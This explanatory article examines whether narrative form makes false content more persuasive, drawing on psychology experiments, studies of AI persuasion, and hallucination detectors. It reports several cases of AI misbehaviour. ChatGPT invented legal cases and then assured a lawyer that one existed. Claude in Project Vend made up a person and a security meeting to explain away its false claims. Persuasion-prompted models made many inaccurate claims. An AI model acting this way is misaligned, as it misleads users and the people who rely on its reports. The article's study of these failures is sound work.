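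Even that experiment presented its content only as a story, so it doesn't show that a story is more believable than a list of the same claims. It's also doubtful how much of this applies to chatbots, because two sentences about a lighthouse keeper probably can't absorb readers the way a nine-page account of a murder can.

### Claims the plot depends on

Green and Brock cite earlier work by Gerrig and Prentice, in which readers absorbed false statements from fiction, including "mental illness is contagious". Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues later tested this effect on general knowledge. Their participants read short stories in which characters mentioned true or false claims, then took a quiz. Those who had read a false claim were more likely to give it as an answer, even though they knew the stories were fiction.

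In 2015, Fazio, Dolan and Marsh tested whether story form makes false content more believable by putting the same false facts into either a coherent story or a list of sentences. Readers found the story more engaging, but the list misled them more. This is probably because people reading a story concentrate on how the events fit together and pay less attention to facts mentioned in passing.

Readers seem more likely to believe a claim in a story when the plot depends on it. *The Role of Causality in Information Acceptance in Narratives* (Dahlstrom, 2010) found that a claim's persuasive effect varied with its place in the story's chain of cause and effect. For example, a story might mention that a lighthouse keeper's lamp burned whale oil and that the nearest doctor lived 30 miles inland. If a couple's move depends on where the doctor lived and nothing depends on the oil, readers should accept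 the claim about the doctor more readily. A follow-up, *The Moderating Influence of Narrative Causality as an Untapped Pool of Variance*, found that greater realism made readers more accepting only of information in the causal chain.

*Alternative “Facts”*, a 2018 conference paper, reports that claims from outside a story seemed truer to people if they helped the story make sense, even when people had learned that the claims were false.

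Together, these results suggest that a story makes its central claims more believable but has little effect on belief in incidental ones, and may even distract readers from them. Story form may therefore make an invented motive more convincing, since motives are usually central, but not a wrong date, which is often incidental.

### The same evidence in a different order

Most comparisons between stories and other texts change the content as well as the form. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie largely avoided this in a 1988 experiment with mock jurors in a murder case. They gave every juror the same evidence but varied its order. Story order followed the sequence of events, while witness order presented the evidence as each witness would have given it, which jumbled the events.

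| Prosecution's evidence | Defence's evidence | Jurors who chose guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

Reordering the evidence, without adding detail or emotion, changed the share of guilty verdicts by up to 47 percentage points. This is probably the cleanest evidence that form matters. But story order helped a side most when the other side lacked it, and when both sides had it, the verdicts were close to those when neither did. The experiment didn't test what happens when people see only one account, as a chatbot's user often does.

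Stories may also be hard to correct because they explain something. Nyhan and Reifler (2015) told people about a politician's sudden resignation and hinted at a link with a scandal. Evidence against the link wasn't enough to undo the damage to the politician's image, but giving another reason for the resignation worked significantly better. Similarly, readers told only that "there is no record that his wife was ill" have no reason for the lighthouse keeper's departure, so they may go on believing she was ill until they find a better explanation.

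### What remains a day later

Some of the strongest evidence for the effect of stories concerns memory. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, asked 985 people to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen review of a hypothetical product was positive. People saw a statistic for one product, such as "4 of 13 sampled reviews were positive", and read about a single review and the experience behind it for another. In one negative review, a customer called Justin gets stale fish and a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant and decides never to return. Everyone gave estimates immediately and again the next day.

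| | Average shift at once | Average shift a day later | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 73% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 32% |

The story was slightly less persuasive than the statistic at first but more than twice as influential a day later. People correctly remembered the kind of information and its direction in 61% of cases for stories and 27% for statistics. Among those who remembered, the gap in influence almost disappeared, so it came from forgetting rather than special trust in stories. Asking people to imagine a typical review when they saw a statistic also made its effect last longer. Concrete context seems to keep a memory distinct from similar ones.

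None of that information was false. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) used a similar design to study what happens after a correction. The researchers showed 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on a hypothetical company, either alone or with a paragraph of reasons. They then told people that the analyst had been talking about a different company, which made the verdict irrelevant. Estimates should have returned to 50%, but they stayed 1.3 points away after a bare verdict and 4.2 points away after a verdict with reasons.

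The effect is small, but it remained even when people learned, before seeing the information, that it was irrelevant. In another experiment, people were also more confident in their estimates after reading a worthless paragraph than after a worthless verdict (41.6 versus 37.6 on a 100-point scale).

Musolff and colleagues use the word "stories" loosely for these paragraphs. One praises a company's leaders for their vision and discipline but describes no events, so it would score low on event sequencing, unlike the review of Justin's dinner. When the researchers replaced the praise or criticism with neutral facts about offices and products, the gap between the paragraph and the bare verdict was only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. They conclude that the evaluative content was responsible, not the qualitative format.

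That is plausible but not certain. The gap with evaluative paragraphs was 2.4 points when people read them as text, and the difference between 2.4 and 0.9 could be due to chance (p is about 0.14, by a rough calculation from the published figures). Either way, the experiment is better evidence about vivid opinions than about stories.

### The average effect

A 2016 meta-analysis by Braddock and Dillard found that exposure to a narrative correlated at 0.17 with beliefs that agreed with it, and at 0.17 to 0.23 with attitudes, intentions and behaviour that did. The correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.35, which is between small and medium. These results show that stories can persuade, but not that they persuade better than other messages.

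The effect depends on the medium and the subject. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015) pooled studies of health communication and found an average correlation of only 0.063 between narrative form and persuasion. Audio and video narratives had a significant effect, but printed ones did not, which is relevant because most chatbot answers are text. Freling and colleagues (2020) compared anecdotes with statistics and found that anecdotes had more influence when people were emotionally engaged, for instance by a severe threat to their own health, and less influence otherwise.

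Going by these results, a false story about a symptom the user is worried about is more dangerous than one about a lighthouse keeper. Sui and colleagues also single out healthcare as a field where narratives are especially persuasive.

### Stories against facts in chatbot conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, twice. Between the two ratings, most of them talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

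The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The storytelling prompt told the model to share personal experiences and build compelling narratives. The information prompt told it to present plenty of facts and evidence. A basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could.

The information prompt was the most persuasive. It moved opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group, 2.29 points more than the basic prompt did. The next-best prompt moved opinions only 1.37 points more than the basic one, so storytelling was at least 0.9 points less persuasive than information. Prompts that produced more factual claims per conversation also tended to be more persuasive, by 0.3 points for each extra claim.

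The information prompt also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Here is the share of their claims that fact-checking rated as accurate:

| Model | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the information prompt, and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Multiplying by the error rates gives roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims in a typical conversation with the information prompt, and about two in the others. So the most persuasive style, which was giving information rather than telling stories, exposed people to several times as many inaccurate claims.

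The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion apparently depended on how much evidence there seemed to be. An invented statistic or reference can add to the apparent evidence just as a real one can, and neither has to be part of a story.

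These experiments measured agreement with political opinions, not belief in a particular false claim, so they can't show that people would believe the same falsehood less if it came in a story. The storytelling prompt may also have been at a disadvantage, since a chatbot has no personal experiences to share. Most of the ratings came immediately after the conversation, when stories have the least advantage. Over a third of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month, but it isn't clear whether the effects of storytelling lasted better than those of information.

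*Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which a model tried to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In one version, the model had instructions to avoid facts. That version changed beliefs less, and its lower use of facts and evidence accounted for 69% of the indirect effects in a statistical analysis of why. The analysis can't establish cause on its own, but its result is consistent with those of the political experiments.

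People may not notice what persuades them, however. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) looked at 73 people who changed their opinions after talking to a model. They were most likely to rate replies with a personal story as the most persuasive. But 83% of changes in stance, the largest share, came with replies that directed people to real organisations or sources. The sample is small, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about people's own reports of why they found an answer convincing.

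Facts also matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, again found that an information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes. But it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign a real petition, raising signatures by 16.2 percentage points. A combination of all the strategies raised them by 23.7 points. Storytelling wasn't one of the eight, so it could still be good at moving people to act.

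In human writing, story form is linked to persuasion. *ARGUS* analysed posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. More story-like arguments succeeded more often, especially those that created curiosity or suspense, though more surprising ones did worse. The researchers describe this as an association, and people who write engaging stories may also be better at arguing in general. The forum's writers could also draw on their own experiences.

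### When a model writes the story

Models can write stories that persuade readers. Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, compared ChatGPT's stories with human-written stories from earlier studies. In three experiments, ChatGPT's stories often absorbed and persuaded readers as well as the human ones did, and readers generally thought of fewer objections to ChatGPT's. Models have improved a great deal since, so current ones can probably do at least as well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which was not limited to stories, found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (an effect size of 0.02), though results varied widely between studies.

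Chu says in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* that readers dislike a story if they believe AI wrote it, whether or not it did. *AI vs. Human Voices* (2024) tested messages that corrected myths about COVID-19 vaccines and found that a human voice was more persuasive than an AI voice, particularly when the message was a narrative. Chatbot users know they are reading a machine's output, so telling a story may make a chatbot's claim less persuasive than the same story would make a friend's. Readers lose this protection when somebody copies the chatbot's answer into an essay or a post under their own name.

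Stories can also make people trust a speaker without changing their opinions. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) tested AI-written accounts of other people's views on a local issue. Accounts that emphasised lived experience produced more respect and trust than accounts made up mostly of opinions, but did not directly change anyone's stance.

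Personal relevance may matter more than narrative craft. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people worked with a model to write stories about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. In one study, the story had the participant wait 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to research training. Writing a personal story shifted attitudes more than reading an expert's story on the same subject, by 0.16 standard deviations on science funding and 0.54 on protecting satellites from cyberattack.

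Both groups had a story, so story form alone can't explain the difference. In a statistical breakdown, most of the indirect effect came from how close the issue felt to the participant's own life, and hardly any from absorption alone. This matters for chatbots because they can fit an answer to the user, whether or not it is a story.

Models also read text written by other models, for example when developers use one model to check another. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) tested false passages in six styles, including blogs, news reports and encyclopedia entries. Narrative and subjective styles misled models more on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning, while formal styles misled them more on simple fact-matching. An automated checker might therefore miss some falsehoods because of how they are written.

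### Form, fluency, confidence and detail

A convincing answer may tell a story, read smoothly, sound certain and contain a lot of detail, and these features are easy to confuse. Dahlstrom (2014) notes that narratives improve comprehension as well as interest, and psychologists have found that people tend to mistake ease of understanding for truth. So a story may be convincing partly because it is easy to follow. But current models write almost everything fluently, so their stories are probably not much more fluent than their lists.

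Confidence and detail are harder to rule out as explanations for why false content persuades. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models' messages were longer and more complex than people's, showed more conviction and contained less hedging. These differences occurred together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered, but none requires a story. Emotional content had no significant effect on persuasion. The models also became less persuasive over successive exchanges, perhaps because people learned to recognise their style.

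*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) is the closest test of trust in story-like answers. People made decisions using an AI's predictions, with or without a narrative explanation written by a model. The explanations made people rely on the predictions somewhat more but barely changed the accuracy of their decisions. There were early signs that the most persuasive explanations made decisions worse. However, the study compared narrative explanations with no explanation, so non-narrative ones might have had the same effect.

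No published experiment seems to have given people the same false answer in different forms and measured how much they believed it. The simplest version would vary story form and confidence separately while keeping the claims fixed:

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| List | Reason for leaving: wife's illness. Season: winter. New home: inland, near a doctor. | Possible reason for leaving: wife's illness. Possible season: winter. Possible new home: inland, near a doctor. |
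| Story | That winter his wife fell ill, and he took her inland to be near a doctor. | Perhaps his wife fell ill that winter, and he took her inland to be near a doctor. |

All four versions make the same three claims in a similar number of words, so if people believed the confident story more than the confident list, neither confidence nor the amount of detail could explain it. Researchers would also need a bare answer ("His wife fell ill") to measure the effect of detail. They would need true answers in every form to distinguish a form that makes people believe everything more from one that makes falsehoods harder to spot.

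The experimenters should ask participants again the next day, after telling some of them that the answer was false. The memory experiments suggest that people might at first find the story no more believable than the list but still remember it better.

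## What story form means for the reliability of model output

On current evidence, story form is a very weak sign that a model's answer is false, so it gives little help to readers who can't check every answer. Whether the model had the facts it needed matters far more, and some of the best-known fabrications aren't good stories.

### Four documented cases

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the deadline for suing. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and it supplied several that didn't exist.

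In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), looked closely at one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The treaty, the bankruptcy law and the three judges in it are real, although one of the judges sits on a different court. ChatGPT made up the parties, the dispute, the ruling and several earlier cases that the opinion cites.

The plot is inconsistent. At first Susan Varghese is suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese. Then the plaintiff is Anish Varghese, who complains that an airline wouldn't let him board an overbooked flight in Bangkok. He files for one kind of bankruptcy and later, without explanation, is going through another. The text stops before reaching a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish" and thought that anyone who read the opening passages would have noticed the problem.

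Schwartz said the fake cases had seemed reliable because they had captions, judges' names and legal analysis "that sounded authentic". So the look of a court opinion convinced him, not a good story. This fits the imitation account better than it fits Sui and colleagues' idea of an impulse towards self-consistent stories. The guessing account also fits, since ChatGPT kept providing cases when Schwartz asked for more.

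The News International's *ChatGPT made up police testimony in New Mexico murder appeal* (2026) reports a more serious case. A defence lawyer's appeal against a murder conviction contained made-up police testimony and witnesses. He said he had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial, and the New Mexico Supreme Court held him in contempt. This kind of invention is harder to catch because the trial was real. Anyone with a legal database can discover that *Varghese* doesn't exist, but finding false testimony means checking the transcript. An invented witness could mislead a court whether or not the testimony made a good story.

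ChatGPT's false account of Arve Hjalmar Holmen was much more coherent than *Varghese*. Holmen, a Norwegian who isn't a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that the privacy group noyb (2025) filed for him, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, and tried to murder the third. It added that the boys had died in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim, that Holmen was serving 21 years in prison, and that the case had shocked Norway. Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, but nobody has accused him of a crime. The account presents a crime, a conviction, a sentence and a public reaction in a sensible order, so nothing in the plot would alert a reader that it was false.

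The evidence for this case is incomplete. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb released only a screenshot, although Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat. Those earlier messages may have supplied some of the real details or steered the answer. The Decoder could not reproduce the accusation with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI attributes the answer to an earlier version of ChatGPT. About 20 months after filing the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending.

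The case that best fits the storytelling view comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. On 31 March 2025, Claude referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, the firm that restocked the shop. When an Andon Labs employee objected, Claude said it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

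Staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes. Claude's notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team, where Claude had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. The date was 1 April, but the meeting never took place. The invented meeting explained the earlier false claims and made them fit the facts staff had pointed out. Human patients sometimes do the same, like the man who explained his four children by saying he had adopted them.

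Imitation could also explain much of this. Claude's instructions described it as the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a home office, so a human shopkeeper was a natural character for it to play. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. In the same experiment, Claude told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist on Venmo, a payment app. That error wasn't part of a story, but it could easily have cost the shop more money than the episode with Sarah did.

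Cases like these become famous because they are striking, so they can't show how often false answers take the form of stories. A false murder conviction is more likely to make the news than a false birthday. But noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that the group's first complaint about ChatGPT's hallucinations, in April 2024, was about a public figure's date of birth. Measuring how often models invent things requires checking a whole set of outputs.

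### An audit of 366 anecdotes

Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, checked a model-drafted book about her own life against other sources. In 2025 she used several OpenAI models to draft 366 daily entries, each built around a first-person anecdote and averaging about 543 words. The documented inputs were a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not the record of her life. Another model later compared the main scene in each entry with her two memoirs, 353,000 words of her writing and talks, and some other sources.

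| Verdict | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The record supports the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | The person or setting is real, but the record doesn't support the scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the record matches the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The record shows that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

Adding the last three rows gives Renze's main result, that 96.7% of the entries failed verification. Some of the unsupported scenes may have happened, since no memoir records everything, and the record contradicted only 5.2% of them. But the models had little information to work from, so a detailed scene was unlikely to match a real event. Most of the scenes are probably inventions, though the audit can't prove it.

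Some inventions recurred across several entries, including children Renze doesn't have, a past as an ocean sailor, and a car crash in adulthood (she did survive one as a teenager). Most of the 12 verified scenes came from her public career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee, or from stories she had told in public for years.

Renze then repeated the task with newer models on a random sample of 60 days. In one version, GPT-5.4 also received relevant excerpts from the record, with instructions to use only supported material and to say when it didn't know. This method, called grounding, was the only change that helped.

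| Entries | Verified | Weak | Unverified | Failed verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 entries, rated again | 1 | 16 | 43 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 without the record | 0 | 1 | 59 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 without the record | 0 | 14 | 46 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 with excerpts | 10 | 26 | 24 | 83.3% |

Grounding raised the number of verified scenes from none to ten. It also raised the number of weak scenes, which put real people or places in unsupported events, from one to 26. Weak scenes are probably harder for a reader to catch, because the details that are easiest to check are true. The accurate details about Holmen's home town and three sons had the same effect. A developer who grounds a model and then spot-checks only names and places could therefore trust the output too much.

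The audit has serious limits. It covers one person's life, and only one model received the excerpts. Models assigned nearly all the labels, and Renze ruled on only four points. One of her rulings corrected the auditor, which had marked true statements about her education as false. Two other raters, also models, agreed with the original audit on whether a scene was verified in 95% and 98% of the entries they sampled, but such agreement is easy to reach when almost no scenes are verified. They agreed on the exact verdict in only 63% and 82% of cases, mostly because the line between "weak" and "unverified" was unclear.

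The prompt is an even bigger limitation. It asked for a daily anecdote about a real person but supplied none, so a model could hardly comply without inventing one. The 100% failure rate shows that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 complied with such a request, not that they include fiction in ordinary answers. Because every entry was an anecdote, the audit also can't show whether stories contain more errors than plain statements.

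### Narrativity as a warning sign

If false answers are more story-like on average, a story classifier might help to flag them. We can estimate how well this would work from the scores that Sui and colleagues published. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false replies, half of the false replies scored above 0.669. About 49% of the true replies did too, assuming that scores are spread evenly between the published quartiles.

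Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's replies are false and a program flags every reply that scores above 0.669. The chance that a flagged reply is false is then:

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.49) ≈ 10.2%

A reader learns almost nothing from the flag about whether a reply is false. At a stricter cut-off of 0.759, the program would flag 25% of the false replies and about 27% of the true ones, so a flagged reply would be slightly less likely to be false than an average one.

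The other two benchmarks give better results. In each row of this table, the cut-off is the score that half of the fully hallucinated replies exceed.

| Benchmark | Cut-off | Hallucinated replies flagged | Truthful replies flagged | Chance that a flagged reply is hallucinated, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.669 | 50% | 49% | 10.2% |
| FaithDial | 0.640 | 50% | 29% | 16% |
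| BEGIN | 0.695 | 50% | 26% | 18% |

Even in BEGIN, more than four out of five flagged replies would be truthful, and half of the hallucinated ones would go unflagged. The results would probably be worse for a modern chatbot, because many of the hallucinated replies in both benchmarks are personal disclosures.

Even a better classifier couldn't reliably use story form to separate true output from false, because true accounts can be stories too. An accurate report of a real murder trial would have the same form as ChatGPT's false account of Holmen. Penalising story form could also just change how models present falsehoods. They might write "Reason for leaving: wife's illness", which is as unsupported as a paragraph about the lighthouse keeper's hard winter.

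### Detectors that ignore style

Other detectors look for signs that the model lacks the facts. To calculate semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues group repeated answers by meaning. If p is the share of answers in each group, then:

Semantic entropy = −sum of (p × ln p) over all the groups

Suppose a chatbot explains the lighthouse keeper's departure ten times, and we group its answers by meaning. If all ten give his wife's illness as the reason, the entropy is zero. If five give her illness, three a better job and two a quarrel, the entropy is about 1.03, which suggests that the model is making up the reason. Wording and story form make no difference, because a one-word answer and a long anecdote with the same meaning go into the same group. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is also zero.

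Kim and colleagues also reword the question to separate two types of error. They call an error a semantic illusion if some rewording corrects it and a confabulation if no rewording does. They used these labels to check how well 14 existing methods detected or corrected each type of error in two small models. Seven of the methods detect errors by estimating the model's uncertainty. When the instructions asked only for an answer, those seven missed an average of 34% of the confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions. When the instructions also invited the model to admit uncertainty, the detectors missed half of the few confabulations that remained. Results varied widely between methods.

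The same detectors were best at flagging answers where the model had expressed doubt under some wording of the question. This can make a detector look better than it is, because readers can already see doubt that is stated in an answer. For detecting confabulations, the model's internal activity was a better signal than stated doubt or inconsistency between answers. This fits the earlier finding that models often contain information about the gaps in their knowledge but don't use it.

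| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated doubt | Only the answer | Confident errors contain none |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers to one question | Misses an error that is the same every time |
| Internal signals | Access to the model's activity | Ordinary users can't see them |
| Rewording the question | About ten versions of the question | Misses an error that survives every version |

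Users who don't know the right answer can still reword a question and see whether the model's answer changes, but two or three attempts may not be enough. One of the models that Kim and colleagues tested answered a typical semantic illusion correctly on only 17% of the rewordings. If attempts are independent, three rewordings have about a 43% chance of producing the right answer at least once, and ten have about an 84% chance. Most of the attempts may be wrong, so when the answers disagree, users have reason to look the answer up rather than trust the most common one.

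### Stories that explain science

A story that explains a scientific paper should leave things out and add comparisons that aren't in the paper, so a detector that treats every departure from the source as an error will reject good explanations. In *Hallucination or Creativity*, Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026) tested several detectors on stories that models wrote from research papers for different audiences.

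One paper described HERMES, a system for outlining structures in medical images. The story compared the system to Hermes, the swift messenger of the Greek gods. Argese and colleagues considered the analogy sound, but a detector that searched the paper for technical terms and similar sentences flagged it as a hallucination. The same detector missed a real error, where the story rendered "FM", the paper's abbreviation for foundation models, as "flash memory".

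Changing the detector's threshold didn't help, because a setting that let more analogies through also let through more errors. A method that rewrites a passage several times and flags ideas that don't survive also rejected useful metaphors. Using language models as judges had mixed results. A small one, Qwen2.5-7B, missed some invented affiliations and wrongly flagged others that were in the paper. GPT-5.1 came closer to human judgement but flagged harmless background information.

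The most stable method, also one of the simplest, listed the people and organisations in the story and checked whether the paper mentioned them. This catches an invented author or university, but it can't catch errors such as "flash memory" or a false claim about cause and effect. Argese and colleagues therefore gave it a weight of only 10% in StoryScore, their overall measure of quality.

Because of that low weight, the overall score can rise even when a model invents more. Further training raised the story-writing model's average StoryScore from 0.560 to 0.787, mostly because the model stopped copying its instructions into the stories. Meanwhile, the average share of people and organisations in the stories that weren't in the source paper rose from 4.3% to 7.5%. Developers therefore need to score quality and accuracy separately.

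The difference between simplification and error depends on what a reader will believe afterwards. The Hermes comparison may leave someone with a vague idea of how the system processes medical images, but nobody will take it literally. The flash-memory sentence gives readers a specific false belief about how the system works. An evaluator could restate each sentence as the plain claim a reader would take from it, then compare that claim with the paper. This would probably handle analogies better than matching words does, although a person or a capable model would still have to decide what readers would take literally. A scene of the researchers celebrating late at night in the lab would fail this test unless the story made clear that it was imaginary.

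### What readers and developers can do

Readers can also break a story into separate claims. An account of why the keeper left may contain a cause, a season and a destination, and the reader may need only the cause. Listing the claims makes it easier to see which ones matter and which have any support.

A model's claims have to be checked against a source outside the conversation. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases. He had already looked for the full opinion without finding it, which was much better evidence about whether the case existed. The invented *Varghese* opinion also named real judges, so correct details in an answer don't establish that the rest is true.

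Kim and colleagues found that it also helps to make "I don't know" an acceptable answer. A user can ask the chatbot to say so if the record gives no reason for the keeper's departure, and to label any guesses. A labelled guess can still be useful, as it was in the experiment on gaps in historical archives.

Developers can supply the facts a model lacks. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for information about people. Kim and colleagues found that methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, while the other methods corrected almost none. The remaining errors show that added text helps only if it contains the missing fact and the model uses it.

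When the source doesn't contain the fact, the model should decline or leave the detail out. In the lighthouse example, the chatbot would give the two dates and say that the reason is unknown. GPT-5.4 was allowed to say it didn't know, yet only ten of its 60 grounded entries contained a supported scene. A second step could compare each scene with the source and delete unsupported ones. Renze planned to do this by keeping an entry's lesson and cutting the anecdote, though she hasn't measured how readers respond.

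The leading models' error rates depend heavily on the task. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, four leading models from 2025 were wrong 28% to 47% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 failed on every anecdote they wrote without the record.

A developer therefore needs an error rate for the actual product. If checkers find ten errors in a random sample of 200 answers, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%. Even if they find none, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. If 1.5% of citations were false, a legal filing with 50 citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one false citation.
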